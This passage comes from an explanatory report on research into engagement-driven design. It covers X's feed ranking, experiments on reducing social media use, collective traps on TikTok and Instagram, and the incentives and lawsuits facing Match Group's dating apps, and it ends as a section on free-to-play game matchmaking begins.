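Some of the same researchers built a feed based on users' values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 141 and 250 people. In the first, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. In the second, they set sliders for the values they wanted more or less of, and watched their feed change. The software then re-ranked each person's own X feed, and the person had to identify it when shown it alongside X's normal ranking, with neither labelled.

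Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report on the project's website that participants who had adjusted one value picked correctly 72.6% of the time and those who had adjusted several did so 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The new order was also almost unrelated to X's. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the average Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.06, which means that the two rankings put only about 53% of pairs of posts in the same order.

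Stated values therefore lead to a very different feed that people can recognise. But recognising it doesn't mean they prefer it or want to use it every day. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds like this could become "value echo chambers", and Milli and colleagues' third feed suggests the worry is reasonable.

Kim and colleagues asked 20 young adults to design news feeds, but the participants never used them, so the study can't show whether people benefit from feeds that follow their stated wishes. Khambatta and colleagues' experiment is more convincing on this question because its 6,488 participants actually received recommendations.

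### Seven weeks on the other feed

In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In total, 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers analysed these two groups separately, so they could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

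Turning on X's ranking algorithm raised reported engagement by 0.14 SD. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 82% of those who moved to the ranked feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. Turning the algorithm off reduced engagement by 0.06 SD, which could be due to chance. Neither change had a significant effect on well-being.

X does not select the chronological feed by default, so the people who began on it had stated a preference by changing a setting. Yet they used X more when the researchers moved them to the feed they had turned down. Their well-being did not detectably improve, as one would expect if the extra use was worth little to them. However, questions about life satisfaction are an imprecise way to judge one app, because someone could enjoy a feed more, or find it more irritating, without feeling any different about life as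 a whole.

About 70% of participants said they used X for serious news. Posts by news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but only 11% of the ranked one, where entertainment accounts and political activists had a larger share. The ranked feed therefore seems worse for people who come to X for news, unless they prefer to get it from activists and commentators.

Turning the algorithm on also moved people's views on several political issues in a conservative direction, and turning it off did not move them back. One likely reason is that people on the ranked feed began following more conservative activists and kept following them. On the chronological feed, these people would see 60% more posts by conservative accounts than people who had never switched. That estimate comes from a small subgroup, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

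This affects the interpretation of the other studies, which all treat followed accounts as people's own choices. If the algorithm also influences whom people follow, the chronological feed already contains some of its effects. Comparing the two feeds would then miss those effects, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge.

### Does a better feed cost engagement?

If X's ranking already held people for as long as possible, any change to it would reduce the time they spent there. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, put this to the test in their six-month experiment, which began shortly before the American election of 2024. An extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X when they used a desktop computer. It applied one of five rankings:

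- one moved constructive posts up;
- one did the same and also moved insults and outrage down;
- one replaced political posts with others that challenged stereotypes about the parties;
- one replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value;
- one added posts from 95 reliable news outlets.

On average, the new rankings reduced time on Facebook by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased it on X by 19 seconds. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly, by 0.03 SD. Outsiders with no access to X's systems made its feed less divisive and kept people there for longer, so a better feed doesn't always reduce engagement, at least on X in that period. Facebook had a similar result when it stopped counting angry reactions.

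But longer visits don't show that users were happier. The researchers also asked whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on these sites, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Overall, the answers were slightly worse under the new rankings, by 0.04 SD. Most of the decline came from the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Both may have depressed or annoyed people, and the posts that challenged stereotypes also replaced political posts that people might have wanted. The answers cover all three sites together, so we can't tell how people felt about X in particular.

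How long users stay, how they rate the experience and how the feed affects politics can therefore change independently. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage came closest to improving the feed without drawbacks. It reduced hostility between the parties, appeared to raise time on X and did not significantly worsen people's experience, although it probably reduced time on Facebook and Reddit. The ranking built on posts that both parties should value reduced time on X. None of the five rankings used what each user had asked to see, so the experiment doesn't settle what drawbacks a feed based on stated preferences would have.

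The changes in time spent are also small, and they exclude phones, where most people use social media. X may also prioritise return visits or advertising revenue over desktop time, and a ranking could improve one of these without improving the others.

A simulation suggests limits to how much a feed can broaden users' attention without reducing engagement. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to five years of Italian Twitter data on how users retweeted politicians and news outlets. In the model, a chronological feed spread people's attention over more accounts and made the audiences of different camps overlap more, but modestly reduced retweets. When the researchers looked for a change that would increase all three, the one they found produced only about a tenth of the chronological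 feed's gains in diversity and overlap.

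## Experiments that help people use social media less

The studies of X changed what people saw, but they could not show whether people stayed longer than they had meant to. Economists have tested this more directly by giving people money or tools to cut down and recording what they do. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an especially informative experiment between March and July 2020, which they describe in *Digital Addiction* (2021). Their 2026 policy brief of the same title updates some of the figures.

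### Payments and self-set limits

The researchers recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phones or social media. Participants installed an app that recorded what they used on their Android phones, and the final sample included 1,933 of them. The researchers counted time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers as social media use, so their measure includes some ordinary web browsing but not TikTok. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps.

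The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39%. People will give up even things they enjoy if they are paid enough, so this does not show that they had been using the apps against their wishes. The more revealing result is that they still used the apps less than the control group after the payments stopped, by 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day in the next three. Using the apps less for a while seems to have made people want them less, as one would expect if use is habit-forming.

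Participants expected this lasting effect but did little to take advantage of it. They learned about the payments three weeks in advance, so someone planning around the habit would have cut down early to make the paid weeks easier. On average, participants cut down by only about five minutes a day before the payments began.

The researchers also gave a random 60% of participants a way to set a daily limit on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and the app closed when the time ran out. Some participants could override a limit at once, others only after a delay of up to 20 minutes, and others not at all. Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, yet 89% set one that restricted their use. Over 12 weeks, people with access to the limits used the apps for 22 minutes (16%) less per day than the control group. Six weeks after the last survey, the reduction was still 19 minutes a day.

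These limits reduced use far more than TikTok's 60-minute prompt for teenagers, probably in part because participants chose the limits themselves and about four in five could not override them on the spot. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks. This is strong evidence of a self-control problem, since people who trusted themselves to stop would have little reason to pay for a restriction.

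The reduction in total phone use was smaller, because about half of the time saved went to other apps. Participants also had step-by-step guidance in the surveys for setting their limits, and Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the feature would have had less effect. Only 5% of the people they first surveyed were already using an app to limit their phone use.

### From 22 minutes to 48

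Allcott and colleagues' best-known estimate is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The limits reduced use by about half that much, and the rest of the estimate comes from an economic model.

The model, like Kleinberg and colleagues', separates what people would choose in advance from what they choose in the moment. An hour on the apps seems worth more in the moment than it did beforehand, and in the model, that difference is temptation. The payments can be used to measure it in dollars. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, or about 22 minutes for each dollar per hour. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, as much as a payment of $1.09 an hour would have. If the limits removed all temptation, then temptation added $1.09 to how much an hour on the apps seemed to be worth.

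The next step is to account for habit. From the 19 and 12 minutes that remained after the payments, the researchers estimate that an extra minute of daily use over three weeks directly adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks, then 0.10, and so on. These additions sum to about 0.49. In the long run, every minute of use therefore sustains another 0.49 minutes, which in turn sustain about 0.24, and so on. Removing temptation for good would remove the whole series:

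long-run reduction = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

This is 31% of the 153 minutes that participants spent on the apps at the start.

The researchers assumed in their model that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, that habits fade at a constant rate, and that one person's use does not affect anybody else's. They also assumed that the limits removed all temptation, which probably makes the estimate too low, because people often overrode the limits. If participants had always obeyed them, the limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day. Most of the alternative assumptions they tried also gave higher estimates.

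However, the effect of the limits shrank slightly over the 12 weeks, which counts against the doubling. If habit works as the model assumes, the effect should have grown as the habit faded. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people's motivation may have weakened, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Unlike the measured 16% reduction, the 31% figure therefore depends on a long-run effect that nobody has yet observed.

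The effect of self-control problems also varies widely between people. Allcott and colleagues estimate, from how strict participants made their limits, that these problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, about 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut down by more than a fifth. Across several survey measures, the benefits of the payments and limits were two to three times as large among people with a stronger wish to cut down or more signs of addiction.

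The results may not apply to the apps or users that cause the most concern today. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so common, and the participants' average age was 34. The effects were similar among those under 30, but nobody under 18 took part.

### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Economists use "addiction" to mean a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Allcott and colleagues found evidence of both, so they use the word. Psychiatrists are more cautious. The DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, lists gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but does not list social media addiction.

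Questionnaires can make addiction look very common. In Allcott and colleagues' first survey, 84% of participants often or always experienced at least one sign of moderate addiction, and 41% at least one sign of more severe addiction. But the moderate signs included checking the phone on waking and using it to relax before sleep, which many people do without harm. Most participants thought their phones improved their lives, and only 19% thought their phones made life worse.

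For a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood asked 380 American Instagram users, with an average age of 44, how addicted they felt and assessed them for symptoms of addictive use, according to The Independent. Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) reports that the study found frequent users overestimated how addicted they were, and that most excessive use was habit. The study also found that believing oneself addicted made self-control harder and increased guilt.

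This is good evidence against treating everyone who feels addicted as if they had a clinical disorder. It is much weaker evidence against the findings of Allcott and colleagues, who also found habit and did not diagnose anybody. A person can have no clinical symptoms and still spend 40 minutes a day more on Instagram than planned. People can also exaggerate their addiction while underestimating their use. Allcott and colleagues' control group repeatedly underestimated their future use of the apps by about 4%, even just after being reminded of their recent use.

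Whether people call their social media use a "habit" or an "addiction" matters, because those who believe they are addicted may conclude that a simple time limit cannot help. The limits did help most adults in the experiment, but "habit" may understate the problem for the small group with serious symptoms.

### What cutting down does for well-being

People who use social media less feel slightly better. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 SD. The limits raised it by 0.04 SD, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from better concentration and less distraction. The researchers detected no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

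Leaving a platform altogether has had similar effects. Allcott and colleagues cite two earlier experiments by Allcott, Gentzkow and other co-authors. In the 2020 experiment, deactivating Facebook for four weeks improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. In the 2025 experiment, an additional five weeks off Facebook or Instagram improved a related index by about 0.05 standard deviations. If well-being follows a bell curve, these effects would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th and 52nd percentiles, respectively.

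An improvement of 0.09 SD is still roughly 25 to 40% of what psychological interventions such as self-help or individual therapy achieve. The experiments lasted only weeks, and the participants' friends mostly stayed on the platforms, so the results may miss some of the benefit or harm of leaving for good. The averages also include many people who had no problem to begin with.

Small effects on well-being are consistent with the evidence of overuse, because someone who scrolls for an extra half-hour may lose that much sleep or reading time without becoming noticeably less happy with life.

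### A $20 billion loss and a larger benefit

Allcott and colleagues also estimated what overuse costs people. In the model, the limits removed 24.3 minutes a day that were worth less than people had thought in the moment. The loss ranges from almost nothing for the first of these minutes to a rate of $1.09 an hour for the last, so the average rate is half of $1.09:

loss = ½ × (24.3 / 60) hours × $1.09 ≈ $0.22 a day

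Over three weeks this comes to about $4.62, close to the $4.20 that people would give up to keep their limits. For 254 million American users, it comes to about $20.3 billion a year. The calculation is only a rough guide because it leaves out the extra use caused by habit and applies the results from one group of volunteers to the whole country.

The estimated benefits are much larger. Aral, Benzell and colleagues ran experiments with 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X for *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025). They asked users how much they would have to be paid to give up a platform for a month, and made real offers, based on those answers, to a random subset. The average answer ranged from $78 for X to $101 for Facebook. This suggests a consumer surplus, or value to users beyond what they pay, of $53 billion to $215 billion a year per platform in the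 United States. Allcott and colleagues, who include an earlier estimate, give a range of $50 billion to over $300 billion.

Even the lowest of these figures is more than twice the estimated loss, although the loss covers several apps and the benefit covers only one. People can therefore overuse an app and still be better off with it. For example, someone might highly value an hour of news from friends and waste another 20 minutes.

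But these surplus estimates may overstate the benefit. They measure how much one person would have to be paid to leave while everybody else stays, and leaving alone may be unpleasant even for someone who wishes the platform had never existed.

### Staying because everybody else does

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked students who used TikTok or Instagram to put a price on three arrangements, each lasting four weeks. In the first, the student would deactivate their account while everyone else stayed. In the second, the researchers would also have asked the other participating students at the university to deactivate. In the third, all participating students, including the one answering, would deactivate together, and students could say how much they would pay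 for this or need to be paid.

The researchers restate the results in *Product market traps in social media* (2026):

| Average among users, or share of group | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when others have also been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave together | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to leave together | 60% | 46% |
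| Users who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |
| All participants who would prefer a world without it | 57% | 58% |

The first row, like other research, suggests that people value these platforms. The third suggests that, on average, the same people would be better off if nobody on campus used them.

The two results are compatible if other people's use of TikTok makes life worse for those who stay off it. Suppose a campus without TikTok is worth zero to the average user. Using TikTok along with everyone else is then worth −$24 to that user, and quitting while everyone else stays would be $55 worse, or −$79. The average user therefore stays, despite preferring a campus without TikTok.

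This trap does not depend on weak will, because a student with perfect self-control would also choose to lose $24 by using the platform rather than $79 by staying away. A time limit would not help, because other people's use leaves those who stay away worse off. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, by contrast, users can always avoid a loss by staying away.

Bursztyn and colleagues asked students who used a platform but preferred a world without it why they stayed. On Instagram, 76% mentioned a fear of missing out and 11% mentioned addiction. On TikTok, the figures were 40% and 33%, so some students may have both problems. As a check, the researchers also asked about map apps. Only 5% preferred a world without them, which suggests that the students were not simply in favour of banning popular apps.

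The trap may be hard to escape even if users agree to leave together. TikTok users would still want $39 to leave after the researchers had asked other students to do so (second row of the table). Each student might therefore be tempted to return if most of the campus left.

The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Most TikTok users would pay for their campus to go without the app for four weeks, while fewer than half of Instagram users would pay anything, and the average is only $6. The answers also depend on the question asked, since only a third of TikTok users would prefer a world without the app.

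The researchers told students that they would carry out the joint deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. They never recruited that many, so nobody has observed what happens when a whole campus leaves. According to the 2024 manuscript of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of the deactivation going ahead at about 45% on average. Students who thought it more likely did not value the platform more highly, which makes it less likely that the negative values arose because students didn't take the question seriously.

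Only 57% of the students who used TikTok and 46% of those who used Instagram agreed to take part. Among the Instagram users, 57% of those who agreed and 39% of those who refused preferred a world without the platform. The combined share is about 47%, which is lower than among participants alone but still large. Older users may depend less on what classmates do, so they could answer differently.

### How much is due to ranking?

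None of these experiments changed how the platforms ranked content. A payment, a time limit or a deactivated account reduces use of everything at once, including the feed, notifications and messages from friends, so researchers cannot tell how much of the estimated 48 minutes is due to ranking and how much to the rest of the product. The tests of chronological feeds do not answer this either, because they did not measure how much of the lost time people had wanted to spend.

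The fear of missing out may also have little to do with ranking. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that Instagram may encourage it with disappearing posts, and TikTok with rapidly changing trends. They point out that a company can gain users by making it worse not to use its product, even if the product doesn't improve.

Personalised ranking can also benefit people. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Morozov, Donnelly and Kanodia, 2023) reports on a randomised experiment at a large online retailer. Some customers saw products in a personalised order, while others saw bestsellers first. The first group searched and bought more. Using a model of how people search, the researchers estimated that personalisation substantially increased consumer surplus, although the retailer's algorithm also gave some weight to profit.

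In this case, more engagement went with a better service. Morozov and colleagues argue that retailers may have good reason to serve customers well, because satisfied customers come back. But shoppers pay for what they choose and usually stop once they have found it. A social media feed is free and has no natural end, so the kind of ranking that helps shoppers find a good pair of shoes could also keep people on a feed for longer than they want.

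Researchers could test whether ranking causes overuse by randomly assigning people to a ranked or a chronological feed and offering both groups the same time limits. If it does, people with the ranked feed should set limits that remove more of their time on it, or pay more to keep the limits. If they use their feed more than the chronological group but don't want to restrict it more, they are probably happy to spend the extra time.

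## Dating apps: do they profit from keeping people single?

Unlike social media users, most people who join a dating app hope to meet somebody and stop using it. Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted". Critics doubt that a company that charges by the month can mean this, because it may lose two customers whenever a couple meets on its app.

Hinge belongs to Match Group, which also owns Tinder, OkCupid and the older website Match.com. Most of the public evidence concerns this one company.

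### What a successful match costs

Suppose that each month a member finds a partner with chance *m* and gives up with chance *g*. Then

expected stay = 1/(m + g) months

share who leave with a partner = m/(m + g)

If m and g are both 0.05, members stay for 10 months on average and half of them leave with a partner. If better matching raises m to 0.15 while g stays the same, three-quarters leave with a partner, but the average stay falls to 5 months. A company that charges a fixed monthly fee then earns half as much from each member.

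But a better app should also make fewer people give up because it isn't working for them. If m rises to 0.08 and g falls to 0.02, 80% leave with a partner and the average stay is still 10 months. The critics' argument therefore depends on how much g falls as the service improves. *Designing Approximately Optimal Search on Matching Platforms* (2021), a theoretical paper, also has people leave either with a partner or still single, but it assumes that single people leave at a fixed rate because of events in their lives. On that assumption, better matching always shortens the average stay.

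Couples also bring in business. They recommend the app to friends, and some split up and come back. If each member who finds a partner leads to *r* further memberships on average, and those members do the same, one original member produces

total membership = 1/(g + (1 − r)m) months

| Chance of a partner, m | Chance of giving up, g | Average stay (months) | Leave with a partner | Total months if r = 0.5 |
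|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 10 | 50% | 13.3 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 5 | 75% | 8 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 10 | 80% | 16.7 |

At a fixed price, better matching pays if g falls by more than (1 − r) times the rise in m, where r is the number of new members each successful member brings in. If every two successful members bring in one new member (r = 0.5), g has to fall by more than half as much as m rises. If g does not fall, better matching pays only if each successful member brings in more than one new member.

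The company can also raise its price. In the second row, where the stay halves, it would break even without referrals if it charged twice as much a month. Some people would gladly pay that to find a partner in half the time, but they would have to believe the app works that fast before they subscribed, and a new member has little way of checking.

### Likes, limits and rankings

On Tinder a user looks at one profile at a time and swipes right to like it or left to pass. When two people like each other, they match and can exchange messages. People who do not pay can like 100 profiles a day on Tinder and eight on Hinge, according to Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed on behalf of six users. A subscription removes the limit. One of the six paid $19.99 for a month of Tinder Gold and later $24.99 for a week of the more expensive Platinum plan. Another bought "roses", which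 mark a like as special, at $3.99 each. Apps also sell boosts, which show a profile to more people for a short time.

*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) describes how dating apps usually choose which profile to show next. The app shows people who have already liked the user, along with new suggestions sorted by the probability that both people will like each other. That probability reflects popularity as well as compatibility, so popular people keep appearing near the top and get far more matches than others, while many users get hardly any.

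Kishimoto and colleagues also found that users of a large dating platform who had few matches were much more likely to leave within the next month, and that the first few matches made the most difference. This doesn't prove that matches keep people on the app, since appealing or active people may get more matches and also stay for other reasons. But it suggests that the rate g, which is fixed in the 2021 model, depends on how well the app serves people.

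The researchers then designed a ranking to keep as many people on the platform as possible. For each possible suggestion, the software estimates how much a likely match would raise each person's chance of staying, and adds the two estimates together. In their example, one candidate would gain most from being shown and another would do most for the user. The software picks a third, because the combined gain is 60% instead of 50%. A tenth match does less to keep someone than a first, so the ranking sends more matches to people who have few. In simulations and in tests on data from a Japanese dating platform, it retained more people than rankings designed to maximise matches or share out exposure fairly.

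Lonely users would probably welcome this, but a match is only a mutual like, and the software counts a user who leaves with a partner as a loss, just like one who leaves in despair. Nothing in this scoring favours a match that leads to a relationship over one that leads to three weeks of messages.

Two of the seven researchers work for CyberAgent, a Japanese internet company, so the interest in retention is partly commercial. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a live experiment with the same goal on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching site. Neither paper shows how Tinder or Hinge ranks people.

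### Would a profit-seeking app arrange bad matches?

The economic model in *Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching* (Wittbrodt, 2025) gives a more reassuring answer than the simple formula. In the model, a single company chooses whom its members meet but cannot force them to pair up. Members are of two types, one more desirable than the other, and the company must rely on what they report about themselves. It offers each type a different pool of people at a different price.

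The model assumes that desirable people gain most from meeting each other. Suppose a relationship is worth 2 for two less desirable people, 5 for a mixed couple, and 10 for two desirable people. Two mixed couples are then worth 10 in total, while pairing the same four people by type gives 12. Wittbrodt proves that the company earns most by sorting people so that everyone meets only their own type and every meeting leads to a match.

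Mismatching people in the cheaper pool would cost the company money as well as make the couples worse off. On this platform, the only way to mismatch the less desirable members is to introduce them to desirable ones. The cheaper pool would then tempt more desirable members to stop paying for the expensive one. Airlines get the opposite effect when they make economy class uncomfortable so that richer passengers pay for something better.

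The result holds even if members pay only while they are single, which is the case critics worry about. So charging single people does not by itself make bad matchmaking profitable.

There are exceptions. The company may profit from mixing the pools if the less desirable members would turn each other down. It may also earn more by shutting these members out. In a version where the company controls how often people meet, it sometimes gives the lower-paying group too few meetings so that others will pay to avoid the wait. This resembles a daily limit on likes that a subscription removes.

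The model also makes good matchmaking easier to sell than it is in practice. It assumes that members know what kind of people they are paying to meet and agree on who is desirable. It also assumes that couples split up at a steady rate and start searching again, so the company never loses a customer permanently. A real app has more to lose if its members marry and stay married.

### What users suspect

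Match Group openly limits free likes and sells ways around the limits. Many users suspect that apps also hide good matches or time them to sell subscriptions. One user, commenting on a report by Top Class Actions (2024), a website about consumer lawsuits, complained of being "flooded" with likes whenever a subscription ended, including eight in one day.

A dating app could increase the likes people receive after their subscriptions end, since it controls which profiles people see and when it notifies them. But people will also notice likes more once they can't respond to them, and those whose likes fell at that point have no reason to report it. A company could easily settle the question by comparing the likes that thousands of users received in the weeks before and after their subscriptions ended.

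### Oksayan v. Match Group

Six users sued Match Group in a federal court in San Francisco on Valentine's Day 2024 and sought to represent other paying customers. They alleged that Tinder, Hinge and a third app, The League, were designed to addict people and that Hinge's slogan, "designed to be deleted", was false advertising. *Dateless?* (Ortutay, 2024) quotes their claim that the apps turn users into "gamblers" looking for rewards that Match deliberately makes hard to get. They blamed unpredictable rewards, a technique also found in games, and notifications that play on the fear of missing a match.

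As evidence of compulsive use, the complaint cites a survey by eHarmony, a rival dating service, in which 90% of single people said they were "addicted" to dating apps and 12% admitted checking one during a date. Most people use the word "addicted" loosely, so these answers are imprecise. The complaint also cites figures from Badoo, another competitor, on 5,000 young people in Britain, which show that men spent 85 minutes a day on dating apps and women 79. That is between nine and ten hours a week, which the complaint rounds up to "over 10 hours". Neither source compares the time people spent with the time they had meant to spend.

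The argument about likes is weaker still. The complaint says users would not buy subscriptions if they were content with the free limits, and treats the purchases as a failure of self-control. But somebody who pays to like more than eight people a day may want to meet more people. The limits are also much better explained by a wish to sell subscriptions than by Match's alleged aim of keeping people swiping for as long as possible, since they cut people off.

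Match called the lawsuit "ridiculous". In a statement carried by Insurance Journal's *Tinder, Other Match Dating Apps Encourage Compulsive Use, Lawsuit Claims* (2024), it said its business model was "not based on advertising or engagement metrics" and that it tried to get people on dates and off its apps. The claim about its business model is largely true. According to the complaint, 98% of Match's revenue comes directly from users, so an extra hour of swiping earns the company little unless it leads to a purchase. But this does not rebut the charge that Match gains when people stay subscribed for more months, because a subscriber who opens Tinder once a week pays as much as one who opens it every hour.

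In April 2024 Match told the court that the claims were "preposterous" and that the users had signed arbitration agreements when they opened their accounts (Berg (2024), in *Tinder, Hinge Seek Arb. In 'Preposterous' Addictive Apps Suit*). It also argued that countless people had deleted the apps after starting relationships through them. The users replied that the agreements were void and "unconscionable", according to Clarkson Law Firm's *Dating app class-action must go to arbitration* (2024). That December the judge sided with Match, put the case on hold and sent the users to individual arbitration. MLex's *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (2025) reports that the case had ended by 3 December 2025.

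No court tested the evidence against Match. The jury in the K.G.M. trial saw Meta's internal documents and heard its executives questioned, whereas the complaint against Match could only assert that the company's own data showed compulsive use. The outcome depended on the apps' terms of service, so it isn't evidence about whether the apps are addictive.

### Messages from suspected fraudsters

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, made more detailed allegations when it sued Match Group in September 2019 over its practices on Match.com. People could join for free, but they had to subscribe to read a message or see who had sent it. When a free member received a message, Match sent them an email saying something like "He just emailed you!" and inviting them to subscribe.

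Many of the senders were scammers. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019), as many as 25 to 30% of the people who registered each day were trying to run scams. Match screened for them and marked suspicious accounts for review. Until mid-2018, the FTC alleged, Match held back messages from those accounts to subscribers until it had finished its review, but let their messages to free members through.

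Between June 2016 and the beginning of May 2018, Match delivered about 4 million messages to some 2.25 million free members that it would have held back from subscribers. More than 250,000 of the recipients subscribed within 24 hours. In its own analysis of almost the same period, Match counted 499,691 subscriptions bought within a day of an advertisement for a fraudulent message. The new subscribers found either the fraudster's message or a notice that the sender's profile was "unavailable".

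Some of these people would have subscribed that day anyway, so the figures overstate the messages' effect. Measuring that effect would require knowing how many similar members subscribed on days when they received no messages. But if the FTC's account is right, Match was counting the sales that followed fraudulent messages while protecting existing customers from the same senders. The harm here is unwanted spending and a worse service, and it has little to do with how long people use an app.

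Match denied the charges, saying the FTC had "misrepresented internal emails and relied on cherry-picked data" (ABC News' *FTC accuses Match.com of tricking people into buying paid subscriptions*, 2019). The company also argued that Section 230 protected it from claims over fraudulent profiles. The FTC answered that it was challenging Match's own advertisements, not the fraudsters' messages (MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Key FTC Claims Against Match.com*).

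On 24 March 2022, Judge Ed Kinkeade permanently dismissed both counts against Match about the fraudsters' messages (court record, PacerMonitor). He ruled that the company was immune from these claims and did not decide whether the allegations were true. The law professor Eric Goldman called the ruling a "rare and surprisingly bad loss for the FTC" (Goldman, *Quick Links from the Past Year, Part 7 (Section 230)*).

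The remaining counts were more about keeping customers. Match had promised six free months to people who bought a six-month subscription and did not "meet someone special". Such a promise could give a company a reason to find people partners, since it loses a renewal fee when it fails. But according to the FTC, Match did not make the conditions clear. Members had to get a photograph approved within seven days, write to five different subscribers every month and claim the offer in the final week. Many who thought they had qualified had to pay for the next six months. The FTC also alleged that Match locked people out of subscriptions they had paid for if they lost a billing dispute, and it quoted employees who called the cancellation process "hard to find, tedious, and confusing".

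In August 2025 Match agreed to pay $14 million to settle these counts, without admitting liability (Bloomberg Law's *Match Group to Pay $14 Million to Resolve FTC Deception Suit* (2025)). Match must now state the terms of its guarantees clearly, offer a simple way to cancel and stop punishing people who dispute a charge. Easier cancellation removes one way of profiting from people who have already decided to leave. The settlement is not evidence that the allegations about fraudsters were true, because the judge had thrown out those counts three years earlier.

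### Couples and paying customers

Dating apps do produce couples. In a July 2022 Pew Research Center survey cited by Insurance Journal, one in ten American adults with a partner had met that partner on a dating site or app. The share is presumably higher among new couples, because the figure includes couples who got together before such services existed. The figure shows that m is well above zero, but it leaves out everybody who tried an app and left without a partner, and it doesn't measure how many of those who met on one would have found somebody anyway.

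Match Group has been losing paying users, so any effort to hold on to them has not been working well. It had 13.8 million paying users in the third quarter of 2026, 727,000 (5%) fewer than a year earlier, according to StockStory's *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026). The number had been falling at about that rate for two years. Revenue fell by only 2.5%, to $891.2 million, because the average payer spent 3% more.

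Match's total does not distinguish between several possible causes of the decline. In the simple model, the number of members settles at the number who join each month multiplied by the average number of months they stay. It falls if fewer people join, if more find partners, or if more give up, perhaps because they are tired of swiping. Some people may also stop paying but keep using the free version.

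Differences between the apps are slightly more informative. trend.at's *Match-Aktie nach Umsatzprognose unter Druck* (August 2026) reported signs that Tinder was stabilising, while Hinge was still growing. Hinge promises people that they will find a relationship and be able to delete the app. Its growth suggests that a reputation for producing relationships can attract enough new members to replace those who leave, although that reputation may come more from advertising than from results.

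### How strong the case is

The public evidence that dating apps deliberately keep people single is weak. Companies have a motive, but its strength depends on how many dissatisfied people quit and how many new members a happy couple brings in. No document or experiment described here shows Tinder or Hinge withholding a suitable partner. The case that Match Group has profited from people's hopes by selling them subscriptions of doubtful value is stronger, but it rests mainly on the FTC's allegations about one website, the most serious of which never reached trial.

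Match Group could largely settle the question with its own A/B tests. For each version of its ranking, it would need to record how many people left because they had found a partner and how many gave up. It could get a first answer from a short survey when people delete their accounts, then survey them again six months later to see which relationships had lasted. The most damaging finding would be that the company had rejected a version because it sold fewer subscriptions, even though it produced more couples. The company could also lift the daily limit on likes for a random group of free users. If they went on more dates and found partners sooner, the company would be using the limit to make the free service worse in order to sell the paid one.

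## Free-to-play games: matchmaking and difficulty set to stop players quitting

A dating app may lose a customer when it works well, but a game can go on for as long as the player enjoys it, so its maker has a good reason to keep it enjoyable. Game companies can also predict when a player is about to stop and choose the next opponent or puzzle to make quitting less likely.

### A free game and the few who pay

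Companies earn money from free-to-play games through advertisements and sales inside the game, such as extra lives, tools or a way past a barrier. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025), in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, give figures for a mobile puzzle game similar to Candy Crush Saga. About 48% of people played again the day after installing it, and 9% played on the 28th day. Over 99% of those who gave up within four weeks had spent nothing, and only 4.1% of those who stayed longer had paid anything during those four weeks. The few who pay often do so repeatedly, and they bring in much of the revenue.

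Such a company therefore needs to keep many people playing to find the few who will pay. The others still help the company by watching advertisements and, in multiplayer games, by serving as opponents for those who pay. Players can also buy items in some games that charge an upfront price, such as the Call of Duty and FIFA series. Much of the public evidence on matchmaking comes from games like these.

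### Choosing opponents by the risk of quitting

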